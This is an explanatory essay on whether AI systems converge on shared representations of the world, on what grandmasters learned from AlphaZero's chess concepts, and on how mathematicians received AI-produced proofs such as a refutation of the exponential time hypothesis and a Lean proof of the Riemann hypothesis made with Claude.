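Vision and language networks do both group cars with cars and dogs with dogs. Koepke and colleagues think this is to be expected, because the networks learn from overlapping internet data. People chose what to photograph, usually put it in the middle of the picture, and described it in words others would understand. So when a network learns to separate cars from dogs, it may be reflecting what interests photographers rather than a division in the world.

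Huh and colleagues also worry that researchers' habits could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. AI researchers often want systems that reason and perform as people do, and they favour designs that suit the available computer chips. Huh and colleagues accept, too, that a system built for one narrow task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, might find a shortcut that has little to do with how other systems represent the world.

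The convergence in one of their examples may come from human vision rather than from the world itself. They arranged colours by how often the colours occur together in photographs and, separately, by how language models trained on text represent colour words. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled how people perceive colours. But manufacturers design cameras to record the wavelengths human eyes respond to, and people with such eyes wrote the text. A creature that saw ultraviolet light and built cameras to record it might arrive at a different arrangement.

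*The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026) suggests a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks converge on the statistics of whatever generates their observations. The comparisons seem to support no more than that. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but adds that the networks alone probably don't explain it, because a representation also depends on the data.

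A better test would use networks trained on data that people had neither selected nor described. The networks trained on simulated orbits partly meet this condition, but researchers found in them only the variables they had looked for, Kepler's and Newton's.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games to imitate. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues used it to look for concepts that people did not already have. They searched its internal numbers for concepts that were poorly represented in human play, and kept those that another version of the network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better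 on the new positions than on the first set.

Four players is a very small sample, and practice might explain some of the improvement, but the result is still evidence that the best human players can learn some concepts that are unfamiliar to them. It is much weaker evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded those that the other network failed to learn. The players and the program also shared a board, rules and a clear definition of winning, which people and an AI system might not share elsewhere.

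### Proofs that nobody yet understands

In October 2026, mathematicians had to deal with unfamiliar reasoning on a much larger scale when OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that involves deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT takes time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero.

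Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of the proof in the same week. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the proof to start with O'Donnell's version (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People could soon restate what the systems had found in terms they were used to.

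Some mathematicians had complained that OpenAI wrote an earlier batch of 712 papers badly. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow replies that the first human versions of proofs are often hard to read too. His own experience shows that being able to check a proof without understanding it is not unique to AI. As a student in 1985, he checked every step of a manuscript by Johan Håstad but had nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. He properly understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

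The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it came without a paper to explain it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

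The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could reasonably claim to understand the announced proof. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians value proofs partly because they can grasp and share the ideas in them, which a correct formal proof need not allow. According to the digest *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

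The length of the proof is not good evidence that its concepts are alien. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge later called that figure a joke, put the true length at about 60,000 pages, and said most of the material was probably unnecessary. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude learned from human mathematics, so one would expect it to use human concepts.

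The Lean code depends directly only on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have already written in Lean. Any new term in the proof must therefore be defined, directly or through other definitions, using terms mathematicians already use. A translation exists in the logicians' sense, though a written version of 60,000 pages is too long for most people to read.
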